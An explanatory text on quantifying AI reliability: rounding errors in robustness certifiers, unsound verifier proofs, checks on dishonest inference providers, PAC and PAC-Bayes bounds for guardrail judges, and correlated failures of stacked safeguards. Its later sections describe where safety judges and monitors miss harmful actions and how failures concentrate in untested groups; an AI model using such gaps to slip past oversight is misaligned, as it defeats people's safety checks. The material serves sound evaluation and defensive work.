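Rounding in the certifier's own arithmetic can also produce false certificates. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes attacks that exploited rounding to find adversarial examples inside certified radii, both for linear models and for a neural network that a prominent verifier had certified. It proposes rounding the certifier's intervals outwards, which keeps the calculation valid for the ideal network but does not account for rounding in the deployed one.

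### Demanding extra margin for the rounding

Rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no Lipschitz constant, however large, holds for the deployed network. Murray's repair keeps the ideal network's constant L and adds a separate bound on the effect of rounding.

Let m be the margin in the ideal network and m̂ the margin in the running one. Suppose rounding changes the margin by at most E₁ at the certified input x, and by at most E₂ anywhere in the ball of radius r around it. Then for every x′ in the ball:

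1. m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E₂, by the limit on rounding in the ball.
2. m(x′) ≥ m(x) − L·r, by the Lipschitz constant.
3. m(x) ≥ m̂(x) − E₁, by the limit on rounding at x.

Together these give

m̂(x′) ≥ m̂(x) − L·r − E₁ − E₂,

and the certifier approves x only if the right-hand side is positive for every competing class. With a margin of 2.0 and L·r = 1.5, the ordinary check has 0.5 to spare. If E₁ is 0.1 and E₂ is 0.2, the certificate survives. If they are 0.2 and 0.4, it does not.

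The certifier calculates these limits layer by layer. The rounding error after a layer is at most the error before the layer, multiplied by the most the layer can amplify it, plus the new error from the layer's own arithmetic. The new error grows with the length of the sums and the size of the numbers in them. The certifier also checks that no number can become too large to store.

Whatever the order of the additions, rounding changes a sum of n numbers by at most about (n − 1)·u times the total of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. In the three-digit example, u is 0.005 and the absolute values total 2010, so every order gives a result within about 41 of the exact sum. This range is wider than the interval [0, 30], but it covers all orders at once.

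That largely removes the need to search for the worst order to get practically sound bounds, though tight bounds still require the search. However, Murray's theory assumes standard rounding rules and does not yet cover fused operations, hardware-specific code or low-precision accelerators, where the differences may be largest.

Fewer inputs receive a certificate after the repair. The table gives the share of test inputs that received one. HIGGS is a physics dataset, and the EMNIST networks recognise handwritten letters and digits.

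| Network | Rounding ignored | With the repair | Repair plus measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| HIGGS | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs are large relative to the radius. The allowance for rounding grows with the norm of the whole input, while L·r grows only with the radius. For CIFAR-10, the input norm is about 207 times the radius. The 62-class letter network has the same architecture, but its ratio is 35, and it loses little more than one percentage point from the repair.

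The last column shows how measurements recover some of the loss. Before deployment, the developer runs the network on x in both single and double precision and measures the difference between the results. Adding a proved limit on the double-precision run's own small error gives a valid bound on the single-precision rounding error at x, usually much tighter than the worst-case bound. The same run also shows how large the numbers inside the network become, which tightens the bound for the rest of the ball.

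The repair replaces a lenient tolerance with a strict one. On CIFAR-10 it withdraws almost three-fifths of the certificates, or about two-sevenths when it uses measurements, although the attack on test images had not shown any of them to be false. A developer who trusts the weights may find that loss too large. But the repair protects developers who use weights from an unknown source. It rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and at the standard radii it certified nothing on the tampered networks.

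If the deployed network runs in double precision, the repaired check approves exactly the same inputs as the original, but in 16-bit arithmetic it approves none.

The way a tool accounts for rounding also affects how many inputs it can verify. GPUPoly, an older verifier that accounts for rounding in the network, adds an allowance to each product in its analysis, and these allowances compound. On four of the five image networks, its single-precision configuration could verify at most 0.02% of the test images as robust and correctly labelled.

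### Near misses in the verification competition

Rounding also makes it harder to judge whether a counterexample is valid. In 2025 the competition's organisers discovered that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice. The first time, they accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property when they reran it. The second time, they also accepted inputs that came within 10⁻⁶ of violating it.

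A tool loses 150 points for a claimed proof that a valid counterexample refutes and gains 10 for a correct answer. With the slack, the number of answers counted as wrong on the main track rose from 62 to 495. All 433 added to that count were claimed proofs, and 382 came from one tool, SobolBox. The tools NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place.

These figures do not show how many of the 433 proofs were wrong. Suppose a property requires a score above zero, and the lowest score the network can produce is 5 × 10⁻⁷. The property holds, but under a slack of 10⁻⁶ an input with that score counts as a violation, and a tool with a correct proof loses 150 points. The slack may also have allowed genuine counterexamples to be accepted after the organisers' machine had rounded them to the wrong side of zero.

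The 2026 rules avoid this problem because a near miss can no longer refute a proof. Their output tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is therefore less harmful than the old one, even though it is a hundred times larger.

If the exact score is just above zero but the reference run rounds it to just below zero, a correct proof about the ideal network counts as wrong. That verdict is defensible for a guarantee about the system as it runs, since the property did fail on a running system.

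### Errors in the verifier's code

A false proof can also come from a programming mistake, which is hard to detect if nobody knows a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property for a set of vision transformers. No other tool refuted any of them, but the results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

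Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, which tests verifiers on problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong labels at chosen points while resisting attacks elsewhere. They kept 206 of these points as hidden counterexamples after strong attacks failed to find them. Any verifier that reports the corresponding properties as proved must be wrong.

The well-known verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou all claimed to have proved false properties. On one network, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all nine false properties in one of their two modes. The error came from a library they shared, which handled average pooling, an operation that averages small windows of an image. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when the window didn't.

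The library's developers have fixed the mistake. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an external optimiser.

Allowing for rounding would not reliably have prevented these false proofs, because a coding mistake can produce an error of any size. The shared library also weakens the common safeguard of comparing two verifiers, because their agreement is less reassuring if both rely on the same code.

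The benchmark cannot be used to estimate how often verifiers are wrong in practice. Its networks take at most 75 numbers as input, and the tools made no false claims about most of these networks. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made none, although neither could handle the transformers.

A formal proof of the method does not remove this risk either. A proof assistant has checked Murray's theory, but not the Python program that applies it. Verifiers would offer a stronger safeguard if each one output a proof that a separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

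### Acceptance ranges from measured rounding errors

One can measure how much results differ between real machines instead of assuming the worst case. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) does this for customers who pay a provider to run a public AI model. A dishonest provider could save money by secretly running a smaller model or using lower precision. Someone else can check by repeating the computation, but another GPU will rarely produce exactly the same numbers, so the check needs a tolerance.

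The team sets it in advance for each operation in the model, such as a matrix multiplication:

1. Run the model on 50 sample inputs on several types of GPU.
2. Record how far the operation's outputs differ between GPUs, as a set of percentiles, and keep the largest value found for each percentile.
3. Multiply these values by 3 as a safety factor.

If a challenger disputes a provider's result, the two compare intermediate results until they narrow the disagreement to one operation. If the provider's output for that operation falls outside a calculated limit on rounding error, that settles the dispute. If it is within the limit, a committee reruns the operation and votes using the measured range.

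For language models and similar networks, the measured ranges were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case limits. The team simulated attacks in which a provider shifts intermediate numbers within the permitted range to change the model's answer. Under the worst-case limits, up to 59% of these attacks succeeded on the language model BERT-large, and up to 13% on Qwen3-8B. A tighter calculated limit, which holds only with high probability, reduced the highest rate to 2.4%. Under the measured ranges, no attack succeeded, even with the factor of 3, and honest runs on 1,000 inputs raised no false alarms.

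A wider limit on rounding error makes the check stricter in Murray, which subtracts the limit from the margin, but more lenient in TAO, where it enlarges the set of outputs that count as honest. With the worst-case limit, TAO's check is complete, meaning it never rejects an honest provider, but some dishonest providers pass.

Murray's measurements keep the certificate sound because a proved limit covers the unmeasured part. TAO's measured ranges have no comparable proof, so its safety factor of 3 has to cover every input and machine outside the calibration. Yao and colleagues found that the percentiles had settled by the fiftieth input, which supports the ranges for similar inputs on the GPUs they tested. But an honest provider's results could still fall outside the ranges if its hardware adds numbers in a different way.

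## PAC bounds: a limit on the failure rate, held with a stated confidence

TAO's measured ranges come from a sample of 50 inputs, which stand in for all later inputs. A PAC bound quantifies the risk of relying on a sample. It converts the number of failures in a sample of tests into a limit p on how often the system fails and a limit α on the chance that an unlucky sample made p too low. Testers only need to run the system, so they can apply such a bound to a chatbot or a whole car. But the bound allows some failures and doesn't identify which inputs cause them.

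### Two tolerances

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The idea comes from *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), which defined what it means for a machine to learn a concept from examples. A learner that sees only a sample cannot be sure of getting everything right, because some kinds of case may be too rare to appear in the sample, and the sample may be unrepresentative by chance.

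Valiant illustrates this with an urn of very many marbles of S types. Some types may be so rare that no sample of reasonable size is likely to include them. But with probability above 1 − 1/h, a random sample of 2h(S + ln h) marbles includes the types of all but at most a fraction 1/h of the marbles in the urn. For 10 types and h = 100, that sample is about 2,900 marbles. "Approximately" refers to the up to 1% of marbles whose types may be missing, and "probably" refers to the chance, below 1%, of a worse sample.

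Valiant used a single number, h, for both tolerances to keep the results simple, and noted that two independent numbers would be more precise. Safety bounds need two numbers because the failure rate a developer accepts is unrelated to the chance that the bound is false.

The original definition also allowed errors in only one direction. The learned program could answer "no" to a small share of the cases that deserved "yes", but never wrongly answer "yes". If "yes" means "safe", such a program is sound but slightly too strict. The simple logical formulas in the paper made one-sided error possible, and Valiant added that other problems may require errors in both directions. By 1988, when Angluin and Laird published *Learning From Noisy Examples*, on how a learner can cope with wrong labels, the field had adopted the name "probably approximately correct learning".

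### When no test fails

The simplest safety bound applies to a system that passes every test. Suppose the system fails on a fraction q of the test distribution, and each test is an independent draw from that distribution.

1. One test comes out clean with probability 1 − q.
2. All n tests come out clean with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which shrinks as q grows.
3. Let p be the rate at which this probability equals α, so that (1 − p)ⁿ = α. Solving for p gives p = 1 − α^(1/n).
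4. If q is above p, a clean run has a probability below α.

A tester who claims after every clean run that the failure rate is at most p therefore makes a false claim with probability below α. For large n, p is close to ln(1/α)/n. This approximation is slightly larger than the exact value, so it is conservative.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is almost 3, so the limit is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons who reported series of operations without complications. For an AI system, 3,000 clean tests give a limit of about 0.1%. The table shows how many clean tests other limits require.

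| Failure limit p | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 6.9 million |

Extra confidence takes relatively few extra tests. Cutting α from 5% to 0.1%, a factor of 50, multiplies the number of tests by 2.3, whereas cutting p by the same factor multiplies the number of tests by 50.

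With few tests, the limit is high. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, use the formula to plan a trial of treatments that might protect hearing during chemotherapy with a drug that damages hearing in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients receive a new treatment and none loses hearing, that is enough to show, with 90% confidence, that the rate of hearing loss under the treatment is below 31%, but the limit is still 28%. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because no one was harmed in such a small sample.

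The bound can also be too strict for a good system. A braking system that fails on 1 stop in 2,000 has half the failure rate that a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 stops without a failure.

### When some tests fail

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, extended the same reasoning to any number of failures. If x of n tests fail, the upper limit p is the rate at which a result of x or fewer failures would have probability α:

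Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tests fail. For x = 0 this reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = α. A lower limit comes from the matching calculation for x or more failures.

A one-sided bound gives only an upper limit on the failure rate and assigns all of α to it. A two-sided interval also gives a lower limit and splits α equally between the two, so its upper limit is higher. The table shows both for 3,000 tests at 95% confidence.

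| Failures | Observed rate | One-sided limit | Two-sided interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 0% to 0.12% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 0.0008% to 0.19% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% | 0.02% to 0.29% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% | 0.16% to 0.61% |

If a system fails three of 3,000 tests, its observed failure rate is 0.1%. Its true rate could well be twice as high, so the tests do not establish a limit of 0.1%.

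A safety claim usually needs only an upper limit on the failure rate, so a one-sided confidence interval suits it best, provided that the testers choose it in advance. MIT's course notes *Confidence Intervals for the binomial parameter p* (2015) give an example of choosing it after seeing the results. A tester plans a two-sided 99% interval for 20 trials, sees no failures, and switches to the one-sided formula because the lower limit is zero anyway. The switch reduces the upper limit from 23.3% to 20.6%, but for some true failure rates, the interval produced by the whole procedure now contains the true rate only 98.7% of the time, below the promised 99%.

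Without such a switch, the Clopper–Pearson interval's coverage never falls below the stated confidence, as the notes prove. Coverage is usually higher, because the number of failures is a whole number and the probabilities therefore change in jumps. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) weighs this guarantee against its drawbacks and mentions that some regulators require such intervals.

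The formula most beginners learn, the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, is much less safe. When the tests find no failures, it gives an interval from zero to zero, as if they had proved that the system can't fail.

### What 95% confidence means

Clopper and Pearson define the confidence as the percentage of repeated samples in which the statement about the rate is correct. This is not the probability that the statement is correct for one particular system.

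A laboratory can meet its stated confidence overall and still be wrong every time it announces its lowest limit. Suppose it tests 1,000 systems 3,000 times each, and announces a limit on each system's failure rate with 95% confidence. Every system actually fails 0.11% of the time. About 37 systems pass all their tests, and the laboratory announces a limit of 0.10% for each of them, which is false. The other 963 or so fail at least once and receive a limit of 0.16% or more, which is true. About 96% of the laboratory's limits are therefore true.

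Calculating a probability for one particular system requires a prior, a judgment made before the tests about how plausible each failure rate is. If the prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, 3,000 clean tests make it 95% probable that the rate is at most 0.1%, almost the same figure as before. If the prior instead reflects earlier versions of the system that all failed about 0.11% of the time, that probability is much lower.

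Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue for using all the available information in the prior. They also warn that a cautious 95% limit can lead to a worse decision when someone uses it in a later calculation. Suppose an old content filter is known to miss 0.05% of harmful messages, and a new one missed none of 3,000. Somebody who treats the new filter's limit of 0.1% as its expected miss rate will keep the old filter, even if all the other evidence suggests that the new one is better. The limit is too strict for this comparison because it is an upper bound on the miss rate rather than an estimate of it.

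### Testing a model on the data that trained it

The bounds so far require test cases that played no part in building the system, because a model can memorise its training examples and a clean result on them proves little. This requirement is a problem for developers of guardrail models, which are language models that judge whether another model's outputs are safe. Labelled safety data are scarce, and every example saved for testing is one fewer for training.

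One remedy is to charge for the choice. Suppose a developer uses n examples to pick the best of N candidate models. A bound that covers whichever candidate wins has to hold for all N at once, so each candidate can have only a share α/N of the allowed chance of error. If the winner makes no mistakes, the limit rises from about ln(1/α)/n to about

(ln N + ln(1/α)) / n.

Labels of k bits can distinguish 2ᵏ candidates, so ln N is k·ln 2, or about 0.69k. With 80-bit labels and 3,000 examples, the limit is about 2%, twenty times the limit for independent tests. A model that takes millions of bits to describe gets no useful limit.

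PAC-Bayes bounds refine this idea. They allow for mistakes on the sample, and they use a prior, fixed before anyone sees the sample, that favours models with short descriptions. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply them to guardrail models. Let q̂ be the model's error rate on the n examples and K the length of its description in bits, including a few bits that record the length itself. The limit p is the largest value that satisfies

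kl(q̂ ‖ p) ≤ (K·ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n))/α)) / n.

Here kl measures how far apart two rates are. It is zero when they are equal and grows as p rises above q̂:

kl(q̂ ‖ p) = q̂·ln(q̂/p) + (1 − q̂)·ln((1 − q̂)/(1 − p)).

The team calculates the same value from an equivalent formula. The true error rate exceeds the error rate on the sample by at most a penalty that depends mainly on the length of the model's description in bits, divided by the number of examples. With confidence 1−α, the bound holds for every model the developer could have described, so it holds for the final model however training arrived at it.

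For example, if a model has a 100-bit description and a 15% error rate on its training sample, the limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence is 34% with 792 examples and 16% with 300,567.

### How to describe a guardrail in 80 bits

A language model with billions of parameters takes billions of bits to write down, but only the bits needed to describe what the developer learned from the sample count toward the bound. These bits describe the adjustment that adapts the base model to a new set of safety rules. They exclude the base model itself because it existed before the sample.

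Lamb and colleagues therefore make the adjustment extremely small. In its smallest form, training changes one number in each layer, so an 8-billion-parameter guardrail with 32 layers has 32 new numbers. Rounded to two bits each, they take 64 bits. A scale factor for each layer, needed to undo the rounding, would add 512 bits. The team's method, LoRA-GT, uses one scale factor for all layers, which cuts the total from 576 bits to 80. A random seed and a record of the developer's chosen settings add a few more bits.

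The tests ran five guardrails from the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families on four collections of labelled prompts and responses. The table gives the range across the five models. The measured error comes from separate test examples, and the certified limits hold with 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Training examples | Measured error | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14–20% | 36–40% |
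| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13–20% | 26–31% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 14–28% | 18–32% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16–21% | 17–23% |

On BeaverTails, the certified limits are close to the measured errors. Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that changes many more numbers, has lower measured errors there, at 14% to 15%. But its adjustments take between 0.8 and 28 million bits to describe, and its certified limit is 100%. A developer who wants the certificate has to accept a judge that makes somewhat more mistakes.

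Even the best certificate allows the judge to be wrong on about one response in six. The error rate also combines safe responses called unsafe with unsafe responses called safe. If only 1% of a chatbot's responses are harmful, a judge that approves everything has an error rate of 1% and catches none of the harmful ones. The share of harmful responses that the judge misses would be more useful for oversight, but it requires a separate bound.

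The certificate also requires the sample to come from the same source as the responses that the judge will evaluate in use. The generating model, its weights, the sampling settings, the system prompt and the mix of user prompts must all be the same. If any of these changes, the developer has to recompute the certificate with newly labelled examples.

In the experiments, the BeaverTails responses came from Alpaca-7B and the Aegis responses from Mistral-7B, so the limits for those two datasets do not cover the responses of any other chatbot. The Egida responses came from a mixture of ten models, so that certificate does not apply to any one of them alone. If each model contributed a tenth of the responses, a judge could be wrong about every response from three of them and still meet a limit of 36%.

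The guarantee also requires that nobody used the sample to build the base model. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware of the base models having been trained on these public datasets. If a base model was trained on one of them, the description leaves out part of what the model learned from the sample, and the limit may be too low.

### Holding some data back

The simpler alternative is to train on most of the examples and test on the rest. On the two small datasets, the PAC-Bayes limit was as much as 27 percentage points lower than the limit from held-out data when the team held back very little. Once they held back about 10%, the held-out limit was lower. On Aegis, the held-out limit became the lower one at about 1%, and on BeaverTails the two limits stayed within 3 points of each other.

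A tenth of Egida is only 79 examples. If a judge gets 12 of those wrong, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its error rate is 23%, well below the 36% to 40% in the table. So PAC-Bayes is useful in practice mainly when a developer can't spare even a tenth of the data, or wants to know which features of a model make it reliable on new cases.

Conformal risk control uses held-out data to adjust a system instead of testing a finished one. Suppose a filter blocks every response whose danger score is above a threshold. The developer collects n labelled responses and picks the highest threshold at which

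(harmful responses let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ p.

The extra 1 allows for the worst outcome on the next response. With 999 labelled responses and p = 5%, the chosen threshold may let through up to 49 harmful ones. The next response from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of being harmful and getting through.

This guarantee has no separate α, because the 5% is an average over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. For a threshold that uses the full allowance, almost half of those samples lead to a true rate above 5%, though usually by no more than about 1.4 percentage points. The faster robustness certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues have the same kind of guarantee. A developer who needs a limit that holds for one particular threshold with 95% confidence must choose a more cautious threshold.

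### Adding up the harmful branches

Tests that find no failures give an upper limit on the failure rate, but leave the lower limit at zero. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a better lower bound on the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its possible answers form a tree, and the probability of a branch is the product of the probabilities along it. For example, if an answer has a 0.01 probability of starting with a certain word, and a 0.2 probability of then continuing with forbidden content, that branch has probability 0.002.

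The method treats an answer as harmful once harmful content appears, whatever follows, so a program can stop there and count the probability of the whole branch. The program explores part of the tree, prioritizing branches that look likely to turn harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches it finds. This total is a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful answer, because unexplored branches can only add to it. A poor search makes the bound less informative, but it still holds with certainty, so no α is needed.

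Such a bound can refute a safety claim. If a developer claims that a model answers a certain prompt harmfully less than once in a billion times, and the probabilities of the harmful branches add up to one in a million, the claim is false regardless of any further testing.

But a lower bound cannot show that a model is safe. A total of zero may mean that there are no harmful branches or that the search missed them. To prove an upper limit in the same way, the program would have to follow branches to a harmless end until they accounted for almost all of the probability. Ordinary models have far too many possible answers for this to be feasible.

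The team let each method generate up to 1,000 tokens. In the results below, the model chose among its ten most likely tokens at each step. Raising the temperature, a sampling setting, makes unlikely tokens more probable. The upper limits come from two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answer in any of these cases.

| Model and subject of the request | Temperature | Proven lower bound | Upper limit from sampling |
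|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosives | 0.2 | 0 | 26% |
| Phi-4, explosives | 1.0 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosives | 0.2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosives | 1.0 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, bank robbery | 0.4 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, bank robbery | 1.0 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 10% |

The two limits are far apart. For Llama's answers about explosives at temperature 1.0, the true probability could be anywhere between one in 2.4 million and one in 19. Most of this gap comes from the small number of samples. An upper limit of 26% corresponds to 12 clean answers, and more samples would lower it quickly.

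The bank robbery results show why one should not rank models or settings by their lower bounds. The bound is about 70 times as high at temperature 0.4 as at 1.0. That could reflect a real difference between the settings, or the search may have found more of the harmful branches at 0.4.

The proof's value also depends on how harm is defined. In three of the four experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained one of three listed terms. In a test about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, one of the terms was the name of a networking tool, so an answer that called such break-ins illegal and then mentioned the tool for "network-related tasks" counted as harmful. The bound on how often the listed terms appear is sound, but the chance of real harm could be lower.

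### How the assumptions fail

The upper limits depend on four assumptions about the tests. When one of them fails, the limit is usually too low, and readers cannot tell this from the number alone.

The first is that the tests are independent draws. Suppose a team writes 100 prompts and produces 30 paraphrases of each. If the system handles all the paraphrases of a prompt the same way, the 3,000 tests contain only as much information as 100. The correct limit after a run with no failures is then about 3%, not 0.1%.

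The test distribution must also match the conditions of use. If a system always fails on one kind of request, and that kind makes up 0.01% of the test distribution, a run of 3,000 tests has a 74% chance of showing no failures, and the limit of 0.1% is true for the test distribution. But if the same kind of request makes up 5% of what users send, the system fails at least 5% of the time in use. Attackers make this worse because they look for such requests. Lamb and colleagues point out that a test distribution may include attacks, but the limit then covers only attacks that arrive in the same proportions later.

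A third assumption is that the checker labels every outcome correctly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a checker notices only half the failures of each kind, a clean run of 3,000 supports a limit of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. If it misses every failure of one kind, the run supports no limit on that kind.

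Many developers now use guardrail models as checkers. The checker either flags a failure or misses it, so the true failure rate is at most the rate of flagged outputs plus the checker's error rate. If the checker flags none of 3,000 outputs, the flag rate is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. If its error rate is certified to be at most 17%, also with 95% confidence, the proven limit on the failure rate is 17.1%. The confidence in that limit falls to 90%, because either bound could be false. The checker can also make the test too strict by flagging harmless answers.

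Finally, the testers must not repeat the test and report only the best result. A system whose failure rate is just above 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If its developer runs 20 fresh sets of tests, the chance of passing at least one set is 64%. To keep the overall chance of a false limit at 5%, the developer can divide α by 20, which raises the number of tests per attempt to 5,989.

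Developers have the same problem when they fix every failure they find and run the same tests again. The new version passes because they built it to pass those tests. They need either a fresh sample or a bound that accounts for how they used the tests to choose the new version, as PAC-Bayes bounds do. Such a bound loosens only slightly when there are few alternatives. Choosing among 1,000 configurations adds at most 10 bits to the description of the chosen version, whereas retraining the whole model can add millions.

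## What a small failure rate becomes in large-scale use

A system can stay within a limit on its failure rate and still cause serious harm. It may run so often that even a low rate produces many failures, the failures may all affect the same people, or someone may look for inputs that make it fail. Tests also reveal little about failures too rare to appear in them, so researchers have developed methods to estimate how often such failures happen.

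### Many uses and many steps

A failure limit of 0.1% allows a million failures in a billion uses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of queries every day.

The expected number of failures is the number of uses times the failure rate, whether or not the failures are connected. The chance of at least one failure is a different quantity. If n uses each fail independently with probability q, that chance is

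1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

For a million queries that each fail with a probability of one in a million, the expected number of failures is 1, but the chance of at least one is 63%. (Angell and colleagues equate the two in a footnote, which is accurate only when n·q is far below 1.)

Small failure rates also add up over the steps of a long task. If an AI agent takes 1,000 steps per task and each step has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, about 63% of its tasks will contain at least one failure. Reducing that to 1% requires a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step.

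Steps in the same task are rarely independent, because an early misunderstanding can spoil everything that follows. The union bound covers this case. It states that the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the steps' individual chances:

P(at least one step fails) ≤ q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ.

The sum counts a task with five failing steps five times, so it can overstate the chance but never understate it. For 1,000 steps at 0.1% each, the sum is 100%, which is no limit at all. The true figure depends on how the failures are spread:

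| Spread of the failures | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| All in the same tasks | 0.1% |
| Independent | 63% |
| Never two in one task | 100% |

A tester can treat the whole task as one test, which avoids having to know how the steps depend on each other. By the zero-failure bound, 299 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of tasks fail. If each task has 1,000 steps, this takes about 300,000 steps, the same number of clean tests needed to show that a single step fails at most once in 100,000 times.

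### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often put several safeguards around a model. They can multiply the safeguards' individual rates to get a combined rate if the safeguards fail independently. Otherwise, the result can be too high or too low, depending on how the system uses the safeguards.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose three layers for a robot controlled by a language model. One checks the plan against instructions and policy, one checks the surroundings, and one controls the movement. A run is safe only if all three layers do their job. In an illustrative example, the layers succeed 95%, 90% and 92% of the time.

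The union bound adds the three layers' failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8%, so at least 77% of runs are safe. Multiplying the success rates gives 78.7%, but this is correct only if the layers fail independently. The exact method multiplies the first layer's success rate by the second's on runs where the first succeeded, then by the third's on runs where both others did. If we assume these last two rates are 94% and 96%, the result is 85.7%. Measuring such conditional rates requires testing the combined system, because separate tests of each layer cannot measure them.

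The paper also offers a formula that adds the rates at which pairs of layers fail together, and wrongly presents it as a tighter lower bound. In the paper's own example, the formula gives 83.0%, which is above the exact value of 82.6% for the same inputs.

If one language model runs several layers, a single misreading can cause them all to fail. For the robot, this makes the simple product too pessimistic, because failures that occur in the same run spoil fewer runs overall. Bensalem and colleagues therefore call the resulting bounds valid but possibly too conservative.

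When harm occurs only if every one of several redundant safeguards fails, assuming that the failures are independent can instead understate the risk. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the combined failure rate is still 10%. A developer who doesn't know how the failures are correlated can prove only that the combined rate is no higher than that of the best single safeguard.

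Suppose a model makes an unsafe plan 1% of the time and then checks its own plans. In a general test it misses 1% of unsafe plans, which suggests that 1 in 10,000 plans would be unsafe and still pass the check. But here the unsafe plans are the model's own mistakes. If it misses half of those, the rate is 1 in 200, fifty times as high.

Long before language models, Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts. AI-written programs have the same problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that a majority vote among five programs gave only 44% of the reliability improvement expected from independent failures, and less than 30% when all the programs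 came from one model.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards for AI agents on 560 actions that should be blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, so each judge missed about half of what the other missed. A layer of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%, but both the rules and one of the judges missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

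This favours combining different kinds of safeguard over adding more judges, at least where nobody is trying to evade the safeguards. Yang could not establish how much of the judges' overlap came from similar models and how much from hard cases. Improving one safeguard may also add nothing to the combined system. In the study, an extra set of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but the judges already stopped every additional action it caught.

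### Failures that all fall on one group

Suppose a chatbot's safety filter works perfectly in every language except one, where it never works, and 0.05% of conversations are in that language. The overall failure rate is then 0.05%, half of what a 0.1% limit allows. In a billion conversations, the filter fails in 500,000, all of them in that language.

More testing of the same kind will not contradict the limit. In 20,000 random tests, the filter would fail about ten times, and the one-sided 95% limit would be 0.085%. These tests would measure the average failure rate accurately, but a tester would discover the problem only by noticing that all ten failures were in the same language.

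In general, if a group makes up a share w of all cases, an overall limit p restricts the group's own failure rate only to p/w. With p = 0.1%, the possible rates are:

| Group's share of cases | Highest possible failure rate in the group |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% or less | 100% |

The rules in Yang's study missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions overall but 52.9% of those in a set that covered cloud services, databases and similar systems. The misses were concentrated there because the rules had not been written for that area, and no attacker was involved.

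The remedy is to test each important group separately, though this protects only the groups that someone has thought to define. For the language above, 2,995 tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The tester has to seek out conversations in that language, because a random sample would need about 6 million conversations to include that many. If a developer wants to set the same limit for 100 groups, with 95% confidence that all the limits hold, each group needs about 7,600 tests without a failure.

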